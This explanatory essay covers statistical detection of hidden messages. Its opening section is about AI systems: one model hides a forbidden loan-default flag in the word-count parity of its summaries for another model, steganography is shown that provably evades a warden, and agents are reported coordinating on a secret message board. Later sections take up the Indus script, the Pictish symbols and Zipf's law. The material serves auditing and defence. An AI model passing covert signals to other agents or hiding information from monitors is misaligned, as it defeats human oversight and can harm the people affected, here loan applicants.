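# Statistical tests for hidden communication in AI outputs

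## What is a hidden message, and what could a statistical test show about it?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not suspect a message exists. Cryptography protects the content of a message but does not hide the fact that someone is sending one. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, trace steganography to antiquity. Herodotus tells how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, mention love letters in which the first character of each sentence spells out a secret. A statistical test for hidden communication is an attempt to detect such a message from regularities in the text or in the reader's behaviour, without knowing the code beforehand.

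### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem in 1983, in a paper published the following year. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if he sees anything that looks like a cipher. They therefore have to plan the escape in letters that he will find harmless. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to trick one prisoner into accepting a forgery as a letter from the other.

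According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the story partly as a ruse to get academics to work on a problem from nuclear arms control that the government still kept classified. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to place sensors in the other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, so each side had to consider how the other's equipment might hide forbidden information in the permitted reports.

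The sender hides the message, the receiver can read it, and the auditor checks for it. Any of these can be an AI system. In covert signalling, one AI system passes information to another, or to itself at a later time, in a form that its overseers cannot read. Covert signalling is a current concern in 2026 because AI agents have begun to coordinate where their developers did not expect it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board during a safety test. Investigators could read those messages, but William Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that adding more AI monitors while the bad behaviour still earns reward could push such agents towards codes that no monitor can read.

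An auditor of a language model is in one respect worse off than the warden, because the auditor has no description of the method used to hide messages. Writers on steganography, such as Anderson and Petitcolas, usually assume that the warden knows the prisoners' method and lacks only their secret key.

### A code made of word counts

Take a lender that uses two AI models. One model reads loan files and writes a short summary of each. The other reads only the summaries and approves or refuses the loans. Every file records whether the applicant has defaulted on an earlier loan, and the lender has told the first model to leave that out. Suppose that the summaries nonetheless tend to have an even number of words when the applicant has defaulted and an odd number when the applicant has not. (The case is invented, and simpler than anything an auditor is likely to meet.)

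Someone who says that these summaries "contain a hidden message" might mean that the word counts show a pattern, carry information, or are used to communicate. The counts show a pattern if they depart from what a process without a message would produce. They carry information if they vary with a fact that the auditor cannot read from the summaries. They are used to communicate if a receiver acts on them. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be worthless for the others.

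An auditor who suspects that word counts carry a message would probably begin by looking for a pattern. This requires a null model, a process without a message whose output shows what a test statistic looks like by chance or habit. The simplest null model here is a fair coin, under which about half the summaries should have an even number of words. Suppose the code is in use and matches the withheld fact 75% of the time, so that word counts are even in 75% of summaries of defaulters and 25% of summaries of other applicants. If the sample has equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters, exactly 50% of all summaries have even counts, as the fair coin predicts, so the frequency test does not detect the code.

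More sophisticated tests on the counts do no better. If a coin toss decides which files record a default, the sequence of even and odd counts has the same probabilities as a sequence of coin tosses, even if the parity always matches whether the file records a default. Streaks and alternations will look random, and so will the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol once the current one is known.

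A pattern can also exist without carrying information. A model that works from a rigid template might write an even number of words in every summary. This is the largest possible departure from a null model that treats parity as a fair coin flip, but the parity cannot carry a message because it never varies. The auditor would see no departure if the null model were the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outputs this model produces when it hides nothing. Whether the text shows a pattern therefore depends on the null model the auditor picks.

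Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, described a one-bit channel that works on the same principle as the word counts. Two parties exchange enciphered messages, and an inspector has a key to decipher them and check that they contain only what the parties agreed to send. Unknown to him, the transmitter can encipher each permitted message with either of two secret keys, and both valid ciphers decipher to the same correct message. The transmitter uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, and the receiver, who knows both keys, works out which one was used. The inspector concludes that the message hides nothing, which Simmons grants is technically true. The bit lies in the choice between two equally acceptable versions, which can also be summaries of 60 and 61 words.

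### Thirty matches in forty

To find the code, the auditor has to compare the summaries with the fact itself. Say the auditor prepares 40 test files and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it will record a default. The first model summarises them, and 30 of the summaries match the suspected code, which is even for a default and odd for none.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that parity has no link to the fact. If it is true, each summary matches with probability one half, and the auditor should expect about 20 matches. Forty coin tosses have 2⁴⁰ equally likely outcomes, about 1.1 trillion, and about 1.22 billion of those contain 30 or more heads. The probability of 30 or more matches by chance is therefore about 0.0011, or one in 900. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is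 not the probability that the summaries contain no code, which also depends on how common such codes are.

Because a coin flip decided the fact, the calculation holds whatever the model's writing habits. A model that wrote even counts nine times in ten would still match only half the time if parity had nothing to do with defaults. This is a large advantage over searching for patterns, which depends on knowing what the model normally writes. The auditor loses this advantage with real loan files, because defaulters differ from other applicants in income, age and much else, and any of those differences might affect the length of a summary.

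The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose parity before looking at the summaries. An auditor who would have counted the opposite code, odd for a default, as equally strong evidence should double the p-value to about 0.002. If the auditor had tried 1,000 unrelated features, such as the number of commas or the first letter of the second sentence, there is about a two in three chance that at least one would do as well as parity by luck. Auditors usually avoid this problem by picking the feature on one set of summaries and testing it on a fresh set.

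### How much information, and how reliable a test

A p-value does not measure how much the parity reveals. For that the auditor needs entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Before anyone looks at the summary, the chance of a default is 50%, and the entropy is 1 bit. Once the word count is known, the odds are 75 to 25, and the entropy falls to about 0.81 bits. The difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. Here it is 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits per summary.

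Even this small leak is useful to a receiver who knows the code. Going by the parity of one summary, the receiver will be right about the default 75% of the time. If the first model wrote nine separate summaries of the same file, a majority vote among them would be right about 95% of the time. An auditor can also combine evidence across summaries, but needs many of them when the leak is weak. If the parity matched the fact in only 55% of cases, each summary would carry about 0.007 bits. A typical sample of 40 would show 22 matches, and chance alone would produce at least that many nearly a third of the time. The auditor would need about 1,000 summaries for a typical result to be as unlikely by chance as 30 matches in 40.

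Mutual information estimated from a small sample is also biased upward, because chance produces some slight imbalance in nearly any sample and the formula counts every imbalance as information. With 40 summaries and no link, the estimate would average about 0.02 bits. An auditor's finding that the mutual information is "above zero" is therefore almost uninformative unless it is reported with the value expected from chance.

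An auditor who runs the test routinely needs to know how often it goes wrong. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the test flags, and recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of real cases that it flags. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe both quantities in the terms of classical statistics, where a false positive is a type-I error. For batches of 40 summaries and a code that matches 75% of the time, both rates depend on the number of matches at which the auditor raises the alarm, as follows.

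| Matches needed for an alarm | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4.0% | 95% |
| 28 | 0.8% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 58% |

The auditor misses four codes in ten at the strictest setting. The best setting depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, and on the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. This share falls when real cases are rare.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a hidden message scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is 0.625 if the auditor scores a single summary by whether it matches, and about 0.99 if the auditor scores a batch of 40 by its number of matches. The code is the same in both cases, so an AUROC means little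 unless the reader knows how much text went into each score.

Counting matches is the best the auditor can do here. Rose and colleagues restate a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which holds that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false positive rate has higher recall than one based on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the data if there is a code divided by its probability if there is none. Each match multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Thirty matches and ten mismatches therefore give a ratio of about 187 in favour of the code. Since the ratio rises with every extra match, the match count ranks batches in the same order. But the lemma applies only when both hypotheses are fully specified, and an auditor rarely knows which feature carries the message or how faithfully.

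A good enough code can defeat even an auditor who controls the fact. In Hopper and colleagues' model, a warden tries to distinguish a source of text that hides messages from one that does not. They measure success by how much more often the warden flags the first source than the second, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The warden may choose the hidden message, much as the lender's auditor chooses the fact. This warden would detect the word-count code, but Hopper and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, other schemes can escape detection. A sender who shares a secret key with the receiver can draw ordinary texts one after another until the key maps one of them to the right bit, and a warden with realistic computing power does almost no better than guessing.

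*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between the information a text contains and the information a particular reader can use. Encrypting a text need not remove any information in Shannon's sense, the sense in which parity carries 0.19 bits, but it can make that information useless to anyone without the key. The paper's example is a message in French for readers who know only English. An auditor who measures no mutual information between a default and the features on a chosen list has therefore learned more about those features than about the summaries, which could still carry information about the default in other ways.

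### Information without intention

If the auditor repeats the test on fresh files and the link holds up, that still does not show that the first model is passing on the defaults deliberately. Mutual information is a property of how often two things occur together, and its definition includes no sender, receiver or purpose. It is also symmetric, so the parity gives exactly as much information about the default as the default gives about the parity. A footprint carries information about the size of a shoe, even if the walker did not mean to communicate it.

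The loan summaries could come to carry information in an equally ordinary way. Suppose the model's summaries usually run to 61 words, and a record of default makes the tone slightly more formal, so that in one place the model writes "the applicant" instead of a surname. That adds one word and changes the count from odd to even. Over many files, the parity matches the default record far more often than would be expected by chance, although nothing in the model's training rewarded a code and no other system has learned to read one. The auditor's coin tosses rule out an accidental association, or one that runs through some other difference between applicants, but they don't rule out this one, because the record of default really does cause the change in parity.

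An unintended leak can still do harm. If the approving model learns to use the parity during training, applicants with an old default will lose loans on grounds that the lender had forbidden. For some purposes, then, the lender may not need to determine intent. But an accusation of collusion does depend on intent, and a correlation between word counts and defaults is weak evidence of collusion.

### Altering the message and watching the reader

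Whether the models are communicating depends on the receiver, so the auditor can test it only by looking at what the second model does. Even if the second model refuses defaulters more often, it might be inferring the default from the wording of the summary or the applicant's low income, without responding to parity at all.

The better experiment is to alter the summaries at random. For each finished summary, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether the version sent to the second model will have an even or an odd number of words, then adds or removes a harmless word such as "also" if necessary. Suppose the second model approves 28 of 40 summaries with an odd count and only 16 of 40 with an even count. Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in a hundred, and neither the applicants' merits nor anything else in the original file can explain it, because the coin determined the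 parity. The auditor should also make edits that leave parity unchanged, by adding two words instead of one, to check whether the second model is reacting to clumsy prose.

If the refusals instead keep following the true defaults after the auditor has scrambled the parity, the second model is getting that information from something other than the parity. If the refusals follow neither, the parity carries information that the second model does not use. In a fourth case, the second model responds to parity, but the first model's word counts are unrelated to defaults, so the parity gives the second model no information about them.

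Postal censors used to alter messages in much the same way. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of one who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The rewording should have made no difference to a grieving relative, so the reply revealed that the recipient was looking for a hidden message in the wording.

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden messages by their effect on the receiver. They argue that senders rarely hide messages for the sake of it, so a hidden message must eventually make a useful difference to what the receiver does. Their measure, the steganographic gap, is how much more a message helps an agent that may know the code than a comparable agent that does not. When the receiver is an AI system, an auditor can often rerun it hundreds of times on slightly different texts, but this requires access to the receiver.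 If the receiver is an unknown agent elsewhere, or a model that will read the text only months later, the auditor cannot yet run the experiment with altered word counts and has at most a correlation.

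## Can symbol statistics show that an undeciphered script is language?

The lender's auditor could choose which files recorded a default and rerun the second model on altered summaries. Archaeologists who study the inscriptions of a vanished culture can do neither, because they have only the signs, and usually not many of them. Several research groups have still looked for evidence that ancient inscriptions record speech, using only the order of the signs.

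No statistic has yet shown that an undeciphered script is language. Nobody in these disputes doubts that the ancient signs meant something, but nonlinguistic symbol systems such as heraldry, traffic signs and weather icons also convey information without encoding speech. The main reason the tests have fallen short seems to be that the researchers who reported positive results had compared the signs with very few real nonlinguistic systems.

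### The Indus signs

The Indus civilisation flourished between about 2600 and 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and north-western India. Its people left about 4,000 inscriptions on seals, small tablets, pottery and tools, using roughly 400 different signs. Scholars have proposed hundreds of decipherments, but none is generally accepted. For more than a century, nearly all of these scholars assumed the signs were writing.

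In *The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (2004), Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued that the Indus signs were religious and political symbols and that the civilisation was illiterate. Their evidence was mostly archaeological. The inscriptions average about five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. The signs did not become more like writing over at least 600 years of use, and excavators have found no pens, styluses or ink pots. Signs also rarely repeat within an inscription. The 17-sign inscription repeats none, which would be odd in a text that records speech, because sounds and words recur.

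People who think the Indus script encodes language usually answer that the longer texts have rotted away. Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.'s supposed "refutation"*, point to a long Indian tradition of writing on cotton, palm leaves and bark. In *$10,000 Prize Announced by Farmer, Sproat, and Witzel* (2004), the critics had already offered $10,000 for a single Indus inscription of at least 50 signs and promised to declare their model falsified if anyone found one.

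### Conditional entropy

Five years later Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, a one-page paper in *Science*, replied with a statistic. They measured the conditional entropy of successive signs:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x).

Here p(x, y) is the share of adjacent pairs in which x comes first and y second, and p(y|x) is the probability that the symbol after x is y.

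A system might have four equally common signs, where A is followed by B or C, B by C or D, C by D or A, and D by A or B, with both options equally likely. Each possible next sign has a probability of 1/2, so the conditional entropy is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. It would be 0 if the signs always ran A, B, C, D in a fixed cycle, and 2 bits if any of the four could come next with equal chance. Conditional entropy measures how tightly a rule constrains the order of the signs, and it would be the same whether the rule came from the grammar of a language or from a convention about which heraldic beasts may stand side by side.

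Rao and colleagues analyzed 1,548 lines of Indus text, with about 7,000 signs of 417 types. They computed the conditional entropy for the 20 most common signs, then for the 40 most common, and so on up to the full set. They did the same for Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit and English, and for human DNA, bacterial proteins and a computer program written in Fortran.

Rao and colleagues also generated two artificial data sets, meant to represent two kinds of real nonlinguistic system. In "type 1", every sign was equally likely to follow any other, and their real example was the Vinča signs of prehistoric south-eastern Europe. In "type 2", each sign had only one possible successor. Their example was the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones, or kudurrus, which they believed appeared in a rigid order following the gods' rank.

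The Indus curve lay among those of the languages, between English words and English letters and close to Sumerian and Old Tamil. The curves for DNA and proteins lay above it, and the Fortran curve lay below it. Rao and colleagues concluded that their results "increase the probability that the script represents language".

### Random signs that look like language

Objections appeared on blogs within days. In the Language Log post *Conditional entropy and the Indus Script* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman had a computer draw signs at random, each independently of the one before. A few signs were common and most were rare, roughly as Zipf's law describes for words. The resulting curve would have fitted in well among those of the languages. Sproat did the same with 400 signs and reported a very good fit to the Indus curve itself.

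These sequences had no rules of order. They fell in the middle of the scale because unequal frequencies are enough to reduce uncertainty. If a computer draws four signs independently, with frequencies of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the conditional entropy is about 1.02 bits, almost the same as in the rule-bound system above. It is this low because someone who always guesses the most common sign will be right about 80% of the time. The type 1 data did not reveal this problem because their signs were equally common as well as random. Sproat, in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* (2010), argued that hardly any real symbol system would have equally common signs, since the things that symbols stand for are not equally common.

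Indus signs, however, depend partly on the signs before them. In the supplement to their 2009 paper, Rao and colleagues reported that predicting a sign without using the previous one is as uncertain as choosing among 69 equally likely signs. Using the previous sign reduces that number to about 27, and using earlier signs as well helps little. Liberman's simulation would show no such drop, so it cannot fully account for the Indus texts.

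The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already addressed this point in *That Word Does Not Exist In Any Language* (2009), which simulated a source with two separate vocabularies that usually draws consecutive signs from the same one. The source chooses at random within each vocabulary, but the current sign still helps to predict the next because it reveals which vocabulary is in use. Characters in comic books would behave like this, as would saints and swans in Renaissance paintings, and Liberman suggested that inscriptions dedicated to different gods might too. Shalizi tried to reproduce only the drop in uncertainty, not the Indus numbers. He objected that Rao and colleagues had not shown their test to be severe, that is, one that a nonlinguistic system would probably fail.

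### Longer blocks

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, answered with a measure that looks beyond pairs. Block entropy is the ordinary entropy formula applied to every run of N signs:

H_N = −Σ p log p,

where the sum is over all blocks of length N and p is the probability of each. For N = 1 it is the entropy of single signs, and the step from N = 1 to N = 2 is the conditional entropy. In the example with four signs, the values in bits are as follows.

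| Rule for the next sign | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either of two signs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Any of four signs | 2 | 4 | 6 |

To compare systems with different numbers of signs, Rao and colleagues calculated block entropy using logarithms to the base of the number of signs, so that the maximum for blocks of length N is always N. For blocks of up to six signs, the Indus texts again had values close to those of the languages. DNA, proteins and a Beethoven sonata had higher values, and Fortran had lower ones. This result does distinguish the Indus texts from the simplest simulations, in which block entropy rises in a straight line because no sign depends on any other.

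The corpus contains only 7,000 signs in total, which is very little data for this purpose. With 417 distinct signs, there are about 174,000 possible pairs and more than five quadrillion possible blocks of six, and many of the inscriptions are too short to contain one block of six. Rao and colleagues used an estimator designed for small samples, and they acknowledge that the estimates become less reliable for blocks longer than six. The more basic problem was still the choice of comparisons, because neither DNA nor a sonata is much like a set of emblems carved on seals.

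### How far should a match raise the odds?

Rao and colleagues complained that their critics were attacking a claim they had never made. They had said only that the entropy values made language more likely when taken with other features of the script, not that the values proved anything. The signs run in lines, usually from right to left. Scribes modified them with added marks, and some signs appear more often at the beginning or end of a text. The Indus people used the signs on many kinds of object. Four inscriptions found abroad contain familiar signs in unusual orders, as they might if they recorded a different language. Rao and colleagues thought it would be highly unusual for a nonlinguistic system to have all these features.

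They compared the entropy result to a glimpse of stripes in a dim jungle. The stripes could belong to a zebra or to a man in a tiger costume. In their view, the glimpse should still make an observer think a tiger more likely, even if nobody has checked whether the antelopes and elephants there also have stripes.

The first part of this is right, and it answers any criticism that rests on a single counterexample. The second part is wrong, because if every animal in the jungle had stripes, seeing them would be no evidence of a tiger. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed statistics if the signs are language divided by their probability if the signs are not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 9 turns even odds into 9 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

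Rahul Siddharthan, a colleague of one of Rao's co-authors, estimated how much this evidence should change someone's mind. In *The Indus argument continues* (2010), he guessed that a new language would fall in the same narrow band as the known ones with probability 0.9, and a nonlinguistic system with probability 0.1. If those guesses are right, someone who thought it 50% likely that the signs are a script should now be 90% sure, and a sceptic who started at 20% should move to 69%. Rao repeated the calculation with block entropies, estimated the two probabilities at 0.93 and 0.1, and reached similar conclusions.

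The 0.9 is reasonable, but the 0.1 is just the width of the languages' band on the graph. They took up about a tenth of the space between the two artificial extremes, and Siddharthan assumed that a nonlinguistic system was equally likely to fall anywhere in that space. Real systems probably fall nearer the middle. A completely rigid order would convey nothing, as Sproat pointed out, and a system with equally common signs would be very unusual. After looking at the graph of block entropies, Siddharthan himself later suggested 0.2, which would halve the ratio.

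Sproat's *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al* (2010) made the same objection to the whole argument, that nobody knew how often nonlinguistic systems give such values. Sproat also found most of the listed script-like features in the Mesopotamian deity symbols, which were certainly not writing. The carvers often set these symbols in lines, with the more important gods first, and joined some of them together. Rao and colleagues also had not listed the features that count against language, such as how short every known text is.

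The argument on Siddharthan's blog ended politely, with Sproat announcing that he had applied for a grant to collect real nonlinguistic corpora and measure both probabilities, and Rao and Siddharthan wishing him luck.

### Pictish stones and seven dice

Meanwhile, a second dispute had begun over the symbols carved on a few hundred stones by the Picts, who lived in Scotland from about 300 to 843 CE. Most of the stones have only one or two symbols. *Pictish symbols revealed as a written language through application of Shannon entropy* (Lee, Jonathan and Ziman, 2010) made a bolder claim than Rao's group had. It presented a procedure for classifying unknown systems, designed for small samples, which classified the Pictish symbols as written language.

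The procedure uses two measures:

U_r = F₂ / log₂(N_d/N_u)

C_r = N_d/N_u + 7 × S_d/T_d

F₂ is the conditional entropy. N_u is the number of different signs and N_d the number of different adjacent pairs, so N_d/N_u is the average number of different successors that a sign has in the sample. U_r is the ratio of the actual uncertainty about the next sign to what it would be if those successors were all equally likely. T_d is the total number of pairs and S_d the number that occur only once. C_r is high when signs have many different successors and few pairs recur. A long text in the four-sign system above would have a U_r of 1 but a C_r of only 2, because each sign has two successors and every pair recurs many times.

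Lee and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these measures, to several hundred samples of text. The tree classifies a system as written language if C_r is at least 4.89, then uses U_r to determine whether the signs stand for letters, syllables or words. A system with a lower C_r might be heraldry, a code such as Morse, or unusually repetitive writing. The tree classified 99.1% of the samples correctly. The Pictish stones had C_r values between 5.6 and 6.2, and the Royal Society, which published the paper, announced in *Unlocking the mysteries of the Picts* that the symbols were "almost certainly writing".

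The 99.1% figure is weak evidence of how often the procedure would mistake emblems for writing, because the only real emblems in the comparison were coats of arms. Sproat tried the procedure on 545 deity symbols from kudurrus. They had a C_r of 8.0 and a U_r of 1.55, so the procedure classified them as a script whose signs stand for words. At Liberman's suggestion, he also tried it on a sequence of 638 "symbols" generated by repeatedly throwing seven dice, which it classified as a syllabic script.

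Lee, Jonathan and Ziman (2010) replied in *A Response to Richard Sproat on Random Systems, Writing, and Entropy* with a test that the dice should fail. They shuffled the signs of each sample 1,000 times and checked whether the real order had a lower conditional entropy than the shuffled ones. The real order had a lower entropy than every shuffle in about 80% of their 286 script samples and in the Pictish samples. Shuffling is a good null model here because it preserves the frequency of each sign and destroys only the order. The test shows that the order of the Pictish symbols is not random, but a list of gods in order of rank would also pass.

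Lee and colleagues accepted the result for the deity symbols. They preferred to define writing broadly, as any system of conventional marks that communicates information. Sproat replied that this definition made the original claim almost trivial, since nobody had doubted that the Pictish symbols conveyed some kind of information.

### Twenty-one corpora

In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat compared seven nonlinguistic corpora with fourteen corpora of writing. The nonlinguistic corpora were Vinča signs, Pictish symbols, Mesopotamian deity symbols, totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania German barns, icons from five-day weather forecasts and Asian emoticons. The writing ranged from Egyptian hieroglyphs and Chinese oracle bones to modern Arabic and English, with Korean coded in two ways. Sproat set aside a small corpus of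 Indus seals to classify at the end.

Conditional entropy did not separate the two groups. Chinese had the lowest value and the kudurrus the highest, although Rao and colleagues had predicted that the kudurrus would lie near the minimum. The kudurru corpus has only 939 symbols, and small samples inflate the estimate, but Sproat tested Arabic samples of different sizes and found the effect too small to explain the result. The Indus seals were in the middle, with languages and emblems both above and below them. Sproat also made 3,373 fake Indus texts by drawing signs at random with their real frequencies. These had higher conditional entropy than most of the corpora but were close to some genuine writing. The two groups were just as mixed in block entropy, which Sproat computed by Rao's method.

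Lee's published tree did worse. It classified all fourteen corpora of writing as language, but also six of the seven nonlinguistic systems, all except the Vinča signs. It classified barn stars, weather icons and emoticons as letters. On these figures, the likelihood ratio for a classification of "language" is 1 divided by 6/7, or about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability that a script is language to 54%. Leaving out the Pictish symbols, whose status is disputed, makes hardly any difference.

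Sproat then devised his own measure. Of the signs that have already occurred in the same text, it gives the share that directly follow the sign they repeat. The text A A B A C D B has three repeats, two of A and one of B, and only the second A directly follows the same sign, so the value is one third. Writing tends to repeat signs at a distance, while emblems often appear in rows of identical signs. The barn stars scored 0.86 and the totem poles 0.63, compared with 0.035 for English and 0.0017 for Hindi.

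The table shows how well the measures separated the two groups. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) follows directly from the rank statistics Sproat published.

| Measure | AUROC | p-value | Corrected for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent repetition | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |
| C_r | 0.86 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Block entropy (best of six lengths) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Conditional entropy (maximum) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1 |

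The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, because Sproat tried twelve measures. After the correction, repetition is still significant at the 0.01 level, but C_r is not.

These results count against Rao's weaker claim as well as the stronger one. Because the groups overlap so much, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for a system in the middle of the range, where the Indus seals are. Seven nonlinguistic corpora are too few to fix the ratio exactly, and a larger collection might show that the entropies have some small value as evidence, but these results don't support a ratio of 9.

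### A verdict on the Indus seals

The repetition measure appears to provide evidence in the other direction. Sproat drew a boundary at 0.10 after seeing the values. Five of the seven nonlinguistic corpora are clearly above it, but only one of the fourteen corpora of writing is (Sumerian, at 0.67). The Mesopotamian deity symbols fall just on the writing side, at 0.099, and Egyptian and the emoticons are on the line. The Indus seals score 0.58. Taken at face value, this is a likelihood ratio of about ten to one against language, but the ratio is shaky because its denominator depends on a single corpus out of fourteen.

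Sproat also combined all the measures in decision trees. He trained 100 trees, each on 16 of the 21 corpora chosen at random, and tested each tree on the remaining five. The trees were right 80% of the time on average, while always answering "writing" would have been right 66% of the time. Of the 100 trees, 98 classified the Indus seals as nonlinguistic.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trees were far from independent. They were trained on largely the same corpora, and 84 of them used only the repetition measure. Sproat also reports that 92 of the 100 trees classified Sumerian, one of the best-understood ancient scripts, as nonlinguistic.

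Sproat traces the error to the length of the texts. He had divided the Sumerian corpus into short texts, and repetition depends on length. Any repetition in a two-sign text must be adjacent, while a long text gives a sign many more chances to recur at a distance. C_r also depends on length, partly because Lee's method adds a marker at the beginning and end of each text. Pairs that include a marker make up a larger share of the total in short texts, which lowers the variety of pairs. Average text length had a correlation of 0.39 with C_r (0.71 without Amharic, an obvious outlier) and −0.49 with repetition.

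The nonlinguistic corpora mostly had shorter texts than the writing, so both measures may have worked largely by detecting short texts. To check, Sproat cut every text to its first six signs and limited each corpus to 500 texts. Some difference remained. The nine corpora with the lowest repetition values were all writing, and the five with the highest were all nonlinguistic, if the Indus seals count as such. The trees that used this version of the measure still classified the seals as nonlinguistic in 85 cases out of 100. But Sproat's accuracy figures for those trees average about 59%, which is worse than always answering "writing".

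Sproat responds that length is relevant. Speech has no upper limit on length, so a real script should eventually produce long texts, and one that never did so in 700 years is suspicious. Even the kudurrus include 19 texts longer than the longest Indus inscription. The argument is serious, but Farmer and colleagues had already made it in 2004 by counting signs, and the classifier adds little. The argument also depends on what the surviving objects were for. Rao and colleagues suggest that the seals recorded the owner, contents or destination of traded goods, which would take only a few signs in any script. A fairer test would compare the Indus seals with seals, labels and name lists in known scripts, and with emblems of the same length.

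Both sides agree that a convincing decipherment would settle the matter. Sproat would also accept a long text, an inscription with a parallel version in a known script, or objects that point to an active culture of literacy. The dispute was still going on in March 2025, when Farmer sent an Indology mailing list a new link to the 2004 paper (Farmer 2025, *Most recent iteration of the same claim*).

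## Why does meaningless material pass tests for language?

The seven dice that passed for a syllabic script are one of many such results, which usually have one of two causes, either of which can ruin a study. Sometimes the null model is so weak that almost anything with some structure will pass the test. In other cases the researcher chose the test or its input data after seeing which choices would give a striking result.

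### Zipf's law and the typing monkey

The best-known statistical regularity of language is Zipf's law, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised in the 1930s and 1940s. If someone ranks the words of a long text from most to least common, the frequency of each word is roughly

p(r) = C / r^α,

where r is the word's rank, p(r) is its share of all the words in the text, and α is close to 1. Zipf found that C was about 0.10 in most languages. The most common word would then make up about 10% of a text, the second 5%, the third 3.3% and the hundredth 0.1%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, these points fall on a straight line with a slope of −α.

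Researchers have often taken such a line as a sign of language, and biologists have reported one in whale song. But Miller (1957) pointed out in *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* that a monkey at a typewriter would produce one too. Suppose the monkey presses the space bar 18% of the time, about as often as a writer of English, and otherwise presses one of 26 letters at random. It never presses the space bar twice in a row. A "word" is whatever comes between two spaces.

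After the first letter of a word, the chance of a space is 18%, so 18% of words have one letter. There are 26 such words, and each makes up about 0.69% of the text. Another 14.8% of words have two letters, but there are 676 of those, so each makes up only about 0.022%. With every extra letter, the number of possible words rises 26-fold, while the frequency of any one of them falls by a factor of 26/0.82, or about 31.7. Rank therefore rises almost as fast as frequency falls, which is very nearly Zipf's law. The exponent is log 31.7 / log 26, or 1.06, and Miller's full formula is

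p(r) = 0.11 (r + 0.54)^−1.06.

Rounded off, this is 0.11/r, compared with Zipf's 0.10/r for real languages.

Wentian Li proved a similar result in 1992 for a typewriter on which the space bar is one of 27 equally likely keys. The exponent for this typewriter is log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01, by a formula that *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* (Back and Wiles, 2021) takes from Li's work. Zipf had explained the law by a "principle of least effort" in communication. Miller concluded that this explanation was unnecessary because random spaces were enough to produce the law.

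### Real texts are not random typing

In 1968 Howes objected that Miller's assumptions don't hold for real languages. In the monkey's text, all words of the same length are equally common and a longer word is always rarer than a shorter one, whereas in English "the" is far more common than "ox". Back and Wiles say that Howes showed Miller's result to be flawed. It is flawed as an account of how people write, but it still works as a counterexample, because the monkey's text is meaningless and its curve looks much like Zipf's.

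Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, noticed that earlier writers had rarely plotted the word-frequency curves of random and real texts on the same graph. To test how similar the two are, they took ten English books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, and simulated random typing with the same number of words as each book. In some versions all the letters were equally likely, and in others their frequencies were unequal, sometimes copied from the book itself. They then compared the real and random texts by the number of different words, the average rank of a word and the spread of the ranks.

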